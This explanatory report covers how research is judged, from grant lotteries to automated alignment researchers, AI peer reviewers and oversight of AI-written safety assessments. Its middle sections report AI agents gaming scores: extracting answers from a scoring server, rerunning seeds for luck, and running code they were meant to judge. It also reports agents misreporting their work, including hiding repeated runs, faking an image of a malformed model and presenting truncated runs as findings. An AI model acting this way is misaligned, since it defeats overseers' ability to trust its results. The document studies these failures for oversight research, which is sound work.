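Replacing a panel's judgment can also remove a preference that helps an underrepresented group. In the Swiss test, the official procedure funded 60 percent of women and 50 percent of men. The simplified procedure with two reviewers would have funded 52 percent of women and 55 percent of men. Bieri and colleagues suggest that panels may have deliberately considered the shortage of women in some fields. The two procedures differ by only four women out of 48, which could be chance. Still, a funder that wants to correct an imbalance can't rely on a lottery to do it.

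### Do unusual ideas get a better chance?

Both funders hoped that lots would help risky research, but neither has published a comparison of how novel the winning projects are under a lottery and under ordinary review. In theory, lots help partly because scientists will propose bolder ideas if they know that a cautious panel won't make the final choice. In New Zealand, 69 percent of respondents said that the draw had no effect on how they approached or wrote their application. One who did change approach concentrated on showing that the project met the "transformative" criterion, which was a response to the screening at least as much as to the draw.

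Critics object that a panel can be just as conservative when it screens proposals as when it ranks them. New Zealand tries to prevent this by making originality a condition of entry. The guidelines tell panel members that a transformative idea "may be challenging to accept" and probably lacks supporting data, and encourage them to focus on a proposal's strengths. Anonymity also keeps members from relying on an applicant's reputation. However, the panels declined more than three-quarters of the proposals up to 2019, and outsiders can't tell whether they rejected the unoriginal proposals or the most unusual ones. At least two of Otago's eight winners in 2026 described building on their own preliminary results, so the draw doesn't fund only untested ideas.

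Switzerland uses ordinary scores to decide which proposals enter a draw, so a doubt shared by all the reviewers can keep a proposal out. Suppose a proposal deserves to be in the top 5 percent, but reviewers mark it down by one standard deviation because it is unfamiliar, which is about the penalty that Boudreau and colleagues estimated for the most novel proposals. It would then rank about 26 percent from the top. In the NIH example, a draw limited to proposals between 15 and 21 percent from the top would exclude it, and one extending to 26 percent would barely include it.

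A funder that uses a lottery to protect novel work therefore needs a wider draw than one that uses it only to break ties. In that example, the wider draw lowers the winners' average quality, measured by reviewers' scores, from 1.11 to 1.07. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how many of the unfamiliar proposals it lets in are good, and neither country's lottery has yet produced the data to find out.

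## How is the work of automated alignment researchers judged today?

In two published experiments, automated alignment researchers (AARs) beat human researchers, and in both, an automatic score decided which methods won. People chose what to measure and looked for cheating, but they didn't have to judge how good each method was. Experts have judged AI-written research directly in only a few studies. In one, they rejected both papers they read. In another, alignment researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance about which of two AI-written proposals was better.

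### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic gave its agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small AI model labels a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and a larger model learns from those labels. The goal is to find a training method that lets the larger model outperform the small one. The small model stands in for human supervisors, and the larger one for future AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

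The score is called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student gets when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher answers 60 percent of questions correctly and the student could reach 80 percent with correct labels. A method that brings the student to 65 percent has recovered a quarter of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

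In the trial, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 hours in total), proposing methods, training models and sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000.

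The agents had an advantage in this comparison, but the gap is still very large. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours in total, and they tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The agents sent their predictions to a server that held the correct answers, and the server returned a PGR, so no reviewer had to judge which ideas were good. This removes disagreement between judges, since the same predictions always get the same score. But the score may not be valid, because a method can get a high PGR without solving the problem on which PGR is meant to measure progress.

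The agents found several ways to do this. Some noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. On coding problems, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, some ran the program. Others trained the same model repeatedly with different random settings and kept whichever result happened to score best. Some extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell.

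Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Patching the test environment led the agents to find new ones, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected the hacked entries and disqualified them. Human judgment therefore still mattered, but people were judging whether a method had broken the rules, which is easier than judging whether an idea is promising.

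Even without cheating, the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and choose methods by their scores on the test data. The researchers therefore tried the two best methods on new kinds of problems. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

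Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its normal training systems. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show that the 0.97 method would also have failed. Wen and colleagues suspect they implemented the idea poorly, but also warn that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

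### Ten failures and a hidden test

The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used stronger safeguards against this problem. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

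For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers calculated how much each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks so that a method could not win on one benchmark alone. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

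They then checked the results in three further ways:

- *A held-out benchmark.* The agents never saw this test or learned its name. For deception, they worked on a benchmark called MASK, and the researchers held back another called DeceptionBench. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test.
- *A behavioral audit.* An AI auditor made up new situations designed to provoke the bad behavior, talked to the model for one, three or five turns, and an AI judge scored the worst thing the model did. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model on almost every combination of failure and length.
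- *Larger models.* The methods kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had worked on.

The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and try on larger models, so for those methods it was partly a selection tool. They did not use the audit results to select anything, so the audit is the cleaner test. The held-out benchmark also varied in strength. For power seeking, it consisted of other text-adventure games from a collection the agents had already worked on, so it could reveal only a narrow kind of overfitting.

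Each agent also had to write a short methods paper before training began, covering the idea, its motivation, earlier work, the data and the training settings. The system froze the paper before any results came in, so the agent couldn't invent a better-sounding rationale afterwards. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and blocked the method if they didn't match. Human reviewers of ordinary papers seldom have either safeguard, since they usually see only a manuscript written after the results are known.

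The system can reduce a failure without eliminating it. On sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed about 23 to 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score in the runs that tested which of its parts mattered.

The appendices to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also show that the check on general abilities was quite loose. A method would usually fail only if a score dropped by more than 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of these drops was statistically significant alone, but all ten would be unlikely to fall by chance.

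### Did the agents really beat 28 researchers?

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented and tested. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

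The study gives two reasons not to treat this as a fair comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is.

If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points above the true value. The researchers submitted only 30 ideas, or about four per failure, and the team averaged each idea's score over three training runs, so luck could add much less to their best score. Luck also raised the scores of the top papers at NeurIPS.

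For three of the seven failures, the agents also had little to beat, because no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Zeros are common because the score is a geometric mean, which is zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. For the other four failures, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to outscore the best human idea.

This doesn't account for the agents' success on the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that agents can find promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and that people can then refine those methods. In 30 new runs, the team gave agents an expert's idea to start from, and these agents did about as well as those that chose their own direction.

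Cheating was less common than the first experiment's description might suggest. A monitoring system and a follow-up review found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In another trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But the agent had used the audit scores to choose its data, so this trial lacked the independent test that makes the main experiment convincing.

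People's opinions influenced both experiments mainly through the choice of tests. In the second study, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. If they accepted a benchmark that measured deception badly, the error would affect every method in the same way, so trying more methods would not reveal it. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that existing tests can measure. By contrast, *hard-to-supervise tasks* lack clear criteria of success, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on these tasks will contain errors that nobody detects.

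### When the authors grade the agents

Most research has no single score to maximize. In AI development generally, people still decide which ideas and results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions of this kind. It used the central questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. The first, from a team that included researchers at the AI Security Institute, was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power to answer each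 question and write a paper. One of the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

Both agents' papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the original researchers'. But they abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests and reported negative results that the evidence didn't support. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

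The same model, Opus 4.8, had produced the methods that beat the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' experiment. There, the agents could try 150 ideas and learned from a score within about an hour whether each had worked. In the open-ended study, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when to start again. The two studies also used different software and tasks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having a score, but it does show that success on measurable problems is weak evidence of how an agent will do on open-ended ones.

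Two grades from two people are too few to show how reliable the grading was. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and had co-authored the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this, and also that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Reviewers can grade blind, at least for proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), they scored AI proposals and recent human papers without knowing which were which.

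Some of the faults are objective, however. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review, and one had no figures in its main text. When the team repeated the second task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared. We can therefore be fairly confident that these papers were bad, but two questions are too few to tell how often agents would fail.

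Kirgis and colleagues chose this design partly because conference acceptance is weak evidence that an AI system does good research. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. At NeurIPS 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9 percent chance of acceptance by the other. At that rate, a developer who submitted ten papers as good as the typical rejected one would get at least one accepted about 80 percent of the time (1 − 0.851¹⁰).

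### A score that needed human readers

Human judgment is sometimes needed even when the goal is measurable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen.

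The final figures depended on which gains people decided to count. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. This fell to 15 percent after the researchers excluded improvements the rules didn't allow and adjusted for the method slowing down training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents' reports would have misled a reader. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and records of their reasoning show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both reports also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which reduces the benefit of using agents.

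A conference reviewer who saw only the finished report could hardly have discovered the repeated runs. Epoch AI's researchers could, because they had the full records. (In the AAR experiment, repeating runs was also the most common form of cheating, and the monitoring system could look for it because it had access to each agent's whole history.)

Agents don't always oversell their work. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and caught five cases in which their own assistants had made up or misreported results. One possible reason they differed from Epoch AI's agents is that Epoch AI's had to improve a number, while these had to write a paper and could present a negative result as a finding.

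### Do experts agree about AI-written alignment proposals?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes the closest equivalent to a grant panel for automated alignment research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in AI safety, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety test hadn't been designed for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, where 5 meant comparable to the work of a full-time researcher in the field.

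Four researchers read each set of three proposals. They first scored them alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured reliability by checking how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Random preferences would match about half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
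|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the safety researchers agreed on 53 percent of comparisons, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Reviewers of grants and manuscripts, whose scores usually correlate at 0.2 to 0.4, would agree on about 56 to 63 percent of such comparisons if their scores followed bell curves. The safety researchers may have agreed slightly less often, but with 370 comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

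Baig and colleagues emphasize that agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent, which they attribute to combining discussion with keeping only the judgments researchers were highly confident in. With discussion alone, agreement across all preferences fell slightly, from 53 to 49 percent. Discussion had also done little to increase agreement between separate groups at NIH and NeurIPS. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent, but the 68 percent figure comes from only 65 comparisons and has a margin of error of at least 11 points.

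Confidence seems the more useful signal, but after discussion the researchers were confident in fewer than one in five of their preferences. Their other preferences did not predict what their colleagues would prefer.

There are several possible reasons for the low agreement. One model wrote all three proposals in a set, so they may have been similar in quality (range restriction). However, agreement was no higher for proposals written for different questions (64 percent among confident judgments), though the method used for those comparisons adds some noise. The researchers also had only six minutes per proposal (90 minutes for fifteen), while grant reviewers usually spend hours. In recordings of the discussions, some disagreements came from someone misreading the text, and others were about whether a technique would work.

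Baig and colleagues built a test with clearer answers by keeping 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Agreement on these pairs was a respectable 77 percent, but they include only cases in which an expert saw an obvious difference. A funder choosing among many plausible proposals would mostly face less obvious differences.

Experts also rarely agreed in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), which covers AI research more broadly. Three graduate students with reviewing experience compared each of 60 AI-written proposals with one derived from a published human paper on the same question. The AI proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of proposal are equally good, because all three judges agreed in only 5 to 12 percent of cases. They would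 have agreed in 11 percent if each had chosen "better", "worse" or "tied" at random.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Even if reviewers agreed on a proposal, that would not show that it leads to good research. Chenglei Si and colleagues tested this in two experiments on ideas about language models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated AI-written ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half sorted these the same way 56 percent of the time.

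For the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the resulting papers. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas, and the AI ideas lost their lead. The first reviewers had apparently made the same error, overrating ideas that sounded original but didn't work well in practice.

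Having people carry out research ideas is expensive. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that can implement hundreds of AI-written ideas in parallel and report the results. The system works on language model training, where an experiment soon shows whether an idea helped. As Baig and colleagues point out, much safety research instead tries to forecast the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and for that work there may be no result to check the experts' judgments against.

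## Can AI reviewers do the judging?

Language models write useful criticism of research papers, and editors have sometimes preferred it to criticism from paid experts. There is much weaker evidence that the models can identify which work deserves funding or publication. Conferences are adopting them anyway, partly because submissions are growing faster than the supply of human reviewers.

### More papers than people can read

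The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, had listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting by November 2026, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. If three of the program committee's 99 members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. Other conferences are growing even faster. ICLR went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in one year.

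STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the problem to AI tools, which let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee responded with five rules, which it calls experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Reviewers see the authors' names, and all authors must be human.
- Every submission is public. This discourages authors from sending in unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers give papers to an AI tool without breaking confidentiality.
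- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. (The count of 1,665 dates from before the video deadline, so the final number may be lower.)
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how. Reviewers remain responsible for their own judgments.

The video is the most unusual requirement. AI has made papers easy to write, but explaining one for half an hour still requires understanding it. Reviewers don't have to watch, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, even if its proof is correct and important. This rule makes sense for a conference, where speakers have to answer questions from the audience. It would work less well for automated alignment research, because the person giving the talk may have had little part in the work.

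NeurIPS (2026) requires reviewers in its position paper track to promise not to write their reviews with AI, because the submissions are confidential.

### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, another large AI conference, ran the biggest trial. For its 2026 meeting, all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one AI review and at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. All the reviews were finished in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 per paper. The conference labeled them as AI-written, and they contained no scores or recommendations.

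In a survey, authors and committee members rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They scored worse on the other three, overemphasizing minor issues more, making more technical errors of their own and giving slightly more bad advice.

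The survey probably makes the AI reviews look better than they are. Respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews the AI had written, and authors favored the AI reviews more than committee members did. Authors may also resent a human review because its score can get their paper rejected, while the AI review had no score.

The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

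Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one planted flaw. It identified 64 percent of the flaws, compared with 43 percent for a model that was given a single instruction to review the paper. It did best on errors of correctness (76 percent) and worst on flaws in a paper's significance (45 percent). Some of the significance flaws appeared in the system's working notes but not in the final review.

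Those figures include the flaws the system caught but not its false alarms. A review with twenty complaints will usually catch more planted flaws than one with five, and respondents did find the AI reviews long and fussy. A language model created the planted flaws, so they may be the kind that language models notice easily.

ICLR gave AI a smaller role in 2025, in a randomized study of about 20,000 reviews by Thakkar and colleagues. A language model suggested improvements to reviews that people had already written. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that 27 percent of the reviewers who accepted the feedback changed their reviews. That figure doesn't measure whether they then judged the papers more accurately.

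### Better than paid experts?

The strongest result in favor of AI comes from King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). They compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good, and the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) reports that former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The AI judge was GPT-5.5 and Claude wrote the AI reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

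The editors' preference is better evidence than GPT-5.5's, since two language models may share an idea of what a good review looks like. But the editors judged the quality of the reviews, and the experiment didn't cover publication decisions. A thorough, constructive and well-organized review can still be wrong about whether the paper matters.

Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviewers had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

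### Can models rank the work?

A funder choosing among proposals needs a ranking as well as criticism. Sandström and Thelwall tested this on 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994. The applications are well known from a 1997 study by Wennerås and Wold, which reported that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores.

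Sandström and Thelwall had six models score each application five times and averaged the results. They chose models small enough for a funder to run on its own computers. On average, a model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22, and the best model reached 0.33. For the 26 applications that two expert panels had scored, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62, though with so few applications the true figure could be from 0.32 to 0.81.

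The models did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full proposal. Sandström and Thelwall therefore call the scores guesses based on patterns. A model may have learned which topics and methods experts tend to like, and could use that to score a proposal without assessing whether the study would work.

The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. They had to rate the applicant's competence after the researchers had removed personal information, and they saw none of the figures. Larger models might also do better.

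*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on AI-written papers. Six automated research systems wrote papers on questions taken from eight prize-winning ICML conference papers. Three AI reviewers assessed 37 of the AI-written papers and accepted 10, which human experts then reviewed. The overall ratings from AI and human reviewers correlated at only 0.29, which was not statistically significant.

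But with ten papers, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so we can learn almost nothing from it. The correlations for soundness (0.77) and contribution (0.84) were significant but nearly as imprecise. All ten papers had also passed the AI review, which restricts their range.

Human reviewers evaluated papers that the AI reviewers had accepted. They found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their evaluations, and their average ratings fell between borderline reject and reject. They knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. The systems that wrote the papers mostly ran on old models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may fabricate less, but that doesn't explain why the AI reviewers missed the fabrications.

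### What agreement with people can show

Both studies treat human scores as the standard. Sandström and Thelwall point out that disagreement among experts limits how closely any model can match them. In the simple model of scores, the limit is the square root of the reliability of the human scores, or 0.50 for one reviewer with an ICC of 0.25.

It is easy to set this limit too low by using the agreement between two reviewers, which is 0.25 in this example. An AI that agreed with a reviewer that closely would be only halfway to the limit. In the Swedish data, a reliability of 0.62 puts the limit at 0.79. The models' 0.22 is far below that, so noise in the experts' scores can't explain most of the shortfall.

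Reaching the limit would not prove that an AI judge is right, either. The table uses the earlier example, in which half of what reviewers agree on is merit and half is a taste for fashionable topics. It compares three AI judges, each of which measures its target without error, with the average score of nine human reviewers.

| What the AI judge measures | Correlation with the human average | Correlation with merit |
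|---|---|---|
| Merit only | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Fashion only | 0.61 | 0 |
| Merit and fashion equally | 0.87 | 0.71 |

A developer who chose the judge that best matched human scores would pick the third and reject the perfect one. The comparison also couldn't distinguish the perfect judge from the worthless one. Similarly, a model that matched the 1994 Swedish scores exactly would have reproduced any bias against women in them. A test of AI judges therefore needs some answers that don't come from reviewers' opinions, such as planted errors or the results of replications.

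### When AI judges AI

Using AI judgments as the standard creates a different problem, because models may favor their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on Epoch's own work met the standard it expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Better models may not fix this. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it.

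If an AI judge adds the same bonus to everything its own model wrote, the bonus skews comparisons between AI and human proposals but cancels out when that model wrote all the proposals, as in much automated alignment research. Even then, the judge may miss the same flaws as the author.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of an error that such a judge could miss. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output length so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer running on GPT-6 Astra might well accept that finding.

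The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built an AI judge to replace the people who compare AI agents' work with that of human professionals, but concluded in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that human judges are still necessary. In one job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a crude, malformed 3D model. The picture would have fooled any human or AI judge who looked only at it.

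### A hundred copies of one judge

An AI review costs so little that a funder could average a hundred of them. Averaging helps less the more strongly the AI reviewers' errors correlate.

Suppose each of k judges has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges correlate at r. When we add up the k errors, the variance of the sum has two parts. The judges' own variances contribute k, and the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different judges contribute r each. Dividing the total by k² gives the variance for the average:

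error variance of the mean = r + (1 − r)/k

If the errors are independent (r = 0), this is 1/k, as in the earlier examples. If all the judges make identical errors (r = 1), it stays at 1 however many there are. For values of r in between, adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. At r = 0.5, a hundred judges have an error variance of 0.505, almost the same as that of two independent judges (0.50).

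The table shows how many independent judges a group is worth.

| Number of judges | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The Swedish data allow a rough estimate of r for different models. The models' scores correlated with the panels' scores at 0.22 on average, or about 0.28 after correcting for noise in the panels' scores (0.22/0.79). If the models had only this in common, two of them would correlate at about 0.08 (0.28²). They actually correlated at 0.34, so they mostly agreed about things that the experts' scores did not reflect. This implies that their errors correlate at about 0.28, and that such models, however many were used, would be no more informative than three or four independent ones.

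That estimate depends on the 26 applications with two panel scores, and some of what the models agreed on may be merit that the experts missed. In *APRES*, models from the same family disagreed less with each other, so copies of a single model should have more correlated errors than different models do.

Adding a human reviewer can therefore help more than adding copies of an AI judge. Suppose the person is as accurate as one AI judge but makes unrelated errors. Averaging their scores gives an error variance of 0.50, slightly lower than the 0.505 from a hundred AI judges at r = 0.5. Adding the person to those hundred, and giving the AI average twice the weight of the human score, reduces the error variance to 0.34. To keep the errors unrelated, the person has to form an opinion before reading the AI review. ICLR's reviewers wrote their reviews before they saw the AI's suggestions, but AAAI's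 reviewers could see the AI review alongside the human ones.

Giving AI reviewers different jobs may also help more than repeating the same one. AAAI's five-stage system caught many more planted flaws than a single instruction did, though it also did more work on each paper.

### Where AI review is useful

AI is most useful for finding specific mistakes that people can then confirm. A person may need days to find a gap in a long proof but only minutes to check it once an AI has pointed to the line. A false alarm then wastes a little time but doesn't lead to a wrong decision. Reviewers can similarly check a reported mistake in code by running it. STOC's *Experimental Program* explains that the 2026 conference offered to check authors' papers before the deadline with a tool based on Google's Gemini model. The reports went to the authors and not to the committee, so authors could correct mistakes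 without risking rejection.

AI reviewers are also more consistent than people. One model can apply the same instructions to every paper, and averaging several runs removes most of the variation between them. At AAAI, authors' ratings of thoroughness varied less for AI reviews than for human ones. This consistency makes an AI's errors easier to study, but the same kind of good work may be rejected every time.

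AI reviews are cheap enough for a conference or funder to run on every submission. All of AAAI's AI reviews cost less than $23,000, while the conference needed more than 28,000 people on its committee.

At least one funder already uses AI to screen proposals. According to Sandström and Thelwall, the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain scores proposals with language models and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick look. It rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts also consider it weak. All other proposals get three full reviews. This has slightly reduced the number of reviews the foundation needs.

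The human check is important. If the foundation's AI were only as accurate as the models in the Swedish test, it would rank about one in eight of the best proposals (the top 18 percent) in its bottom quarter. That is better than the one in four expected by chance, but far too many to reject without a person reading them.

Sandström and Thelwall suggest that AI scores could also break ties near the funding line. If the scores contain any information about merit, this should pick slightly better proposals than drawing lots. But applicants could learn what the model scores highly and write for it, a worry that some of AAAI's respondents raised about papers. The scores would also favor the same kinds of proposals in every close case, whereas a draw gives an unfashionable proposal the same chance as any other.

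## What does weak human judgment imply for alignment research produced at scale?

Weak judgment does less damage than one might expect if reviewers' mistakes are random, because even poor reviewers can find good work in a large pool. It becomes dangerous when reviewers all make the same mistake, especially if the AI agents doing the research have learned what reviewers like. Researchers disagree about how much this threatens alignment research.

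### Human overseers as a funding body

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people check the next. Agents and human researchers study the new generation and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is reassuring, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

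At first, people choose what to measure and weigh the evidence themselves. Later, agents invent their own measures and increasingly write the assessments, while people judge the finished work and decide where to spend resources. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare people in this later role to a funding body evaluating the outputs of a grant.

They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research. The problem starts with tasks that are hard to supervise. One is deciding what to conclude from an experiment about a property nobody can measure directly. Developers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they rely on substitutes, such as staged tests of honesty, and have to judge how much these show. Another hard task is combining many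 uncertain findings into one probability. Routine work also requires such judgments, as when an agent running safety tests has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

People get these judgments wrong too. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without good evidence. But Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI agents' research to be harder to spot, partly because developers train the agents on human approval. This training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

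For example, suppose an agent's papers contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They find ten errors and miss ten. If training then removes nine of the obvious errors, reviewers find about two errors and miss about nine. The research looks far better to them, but nearly as many undetected errors remain.

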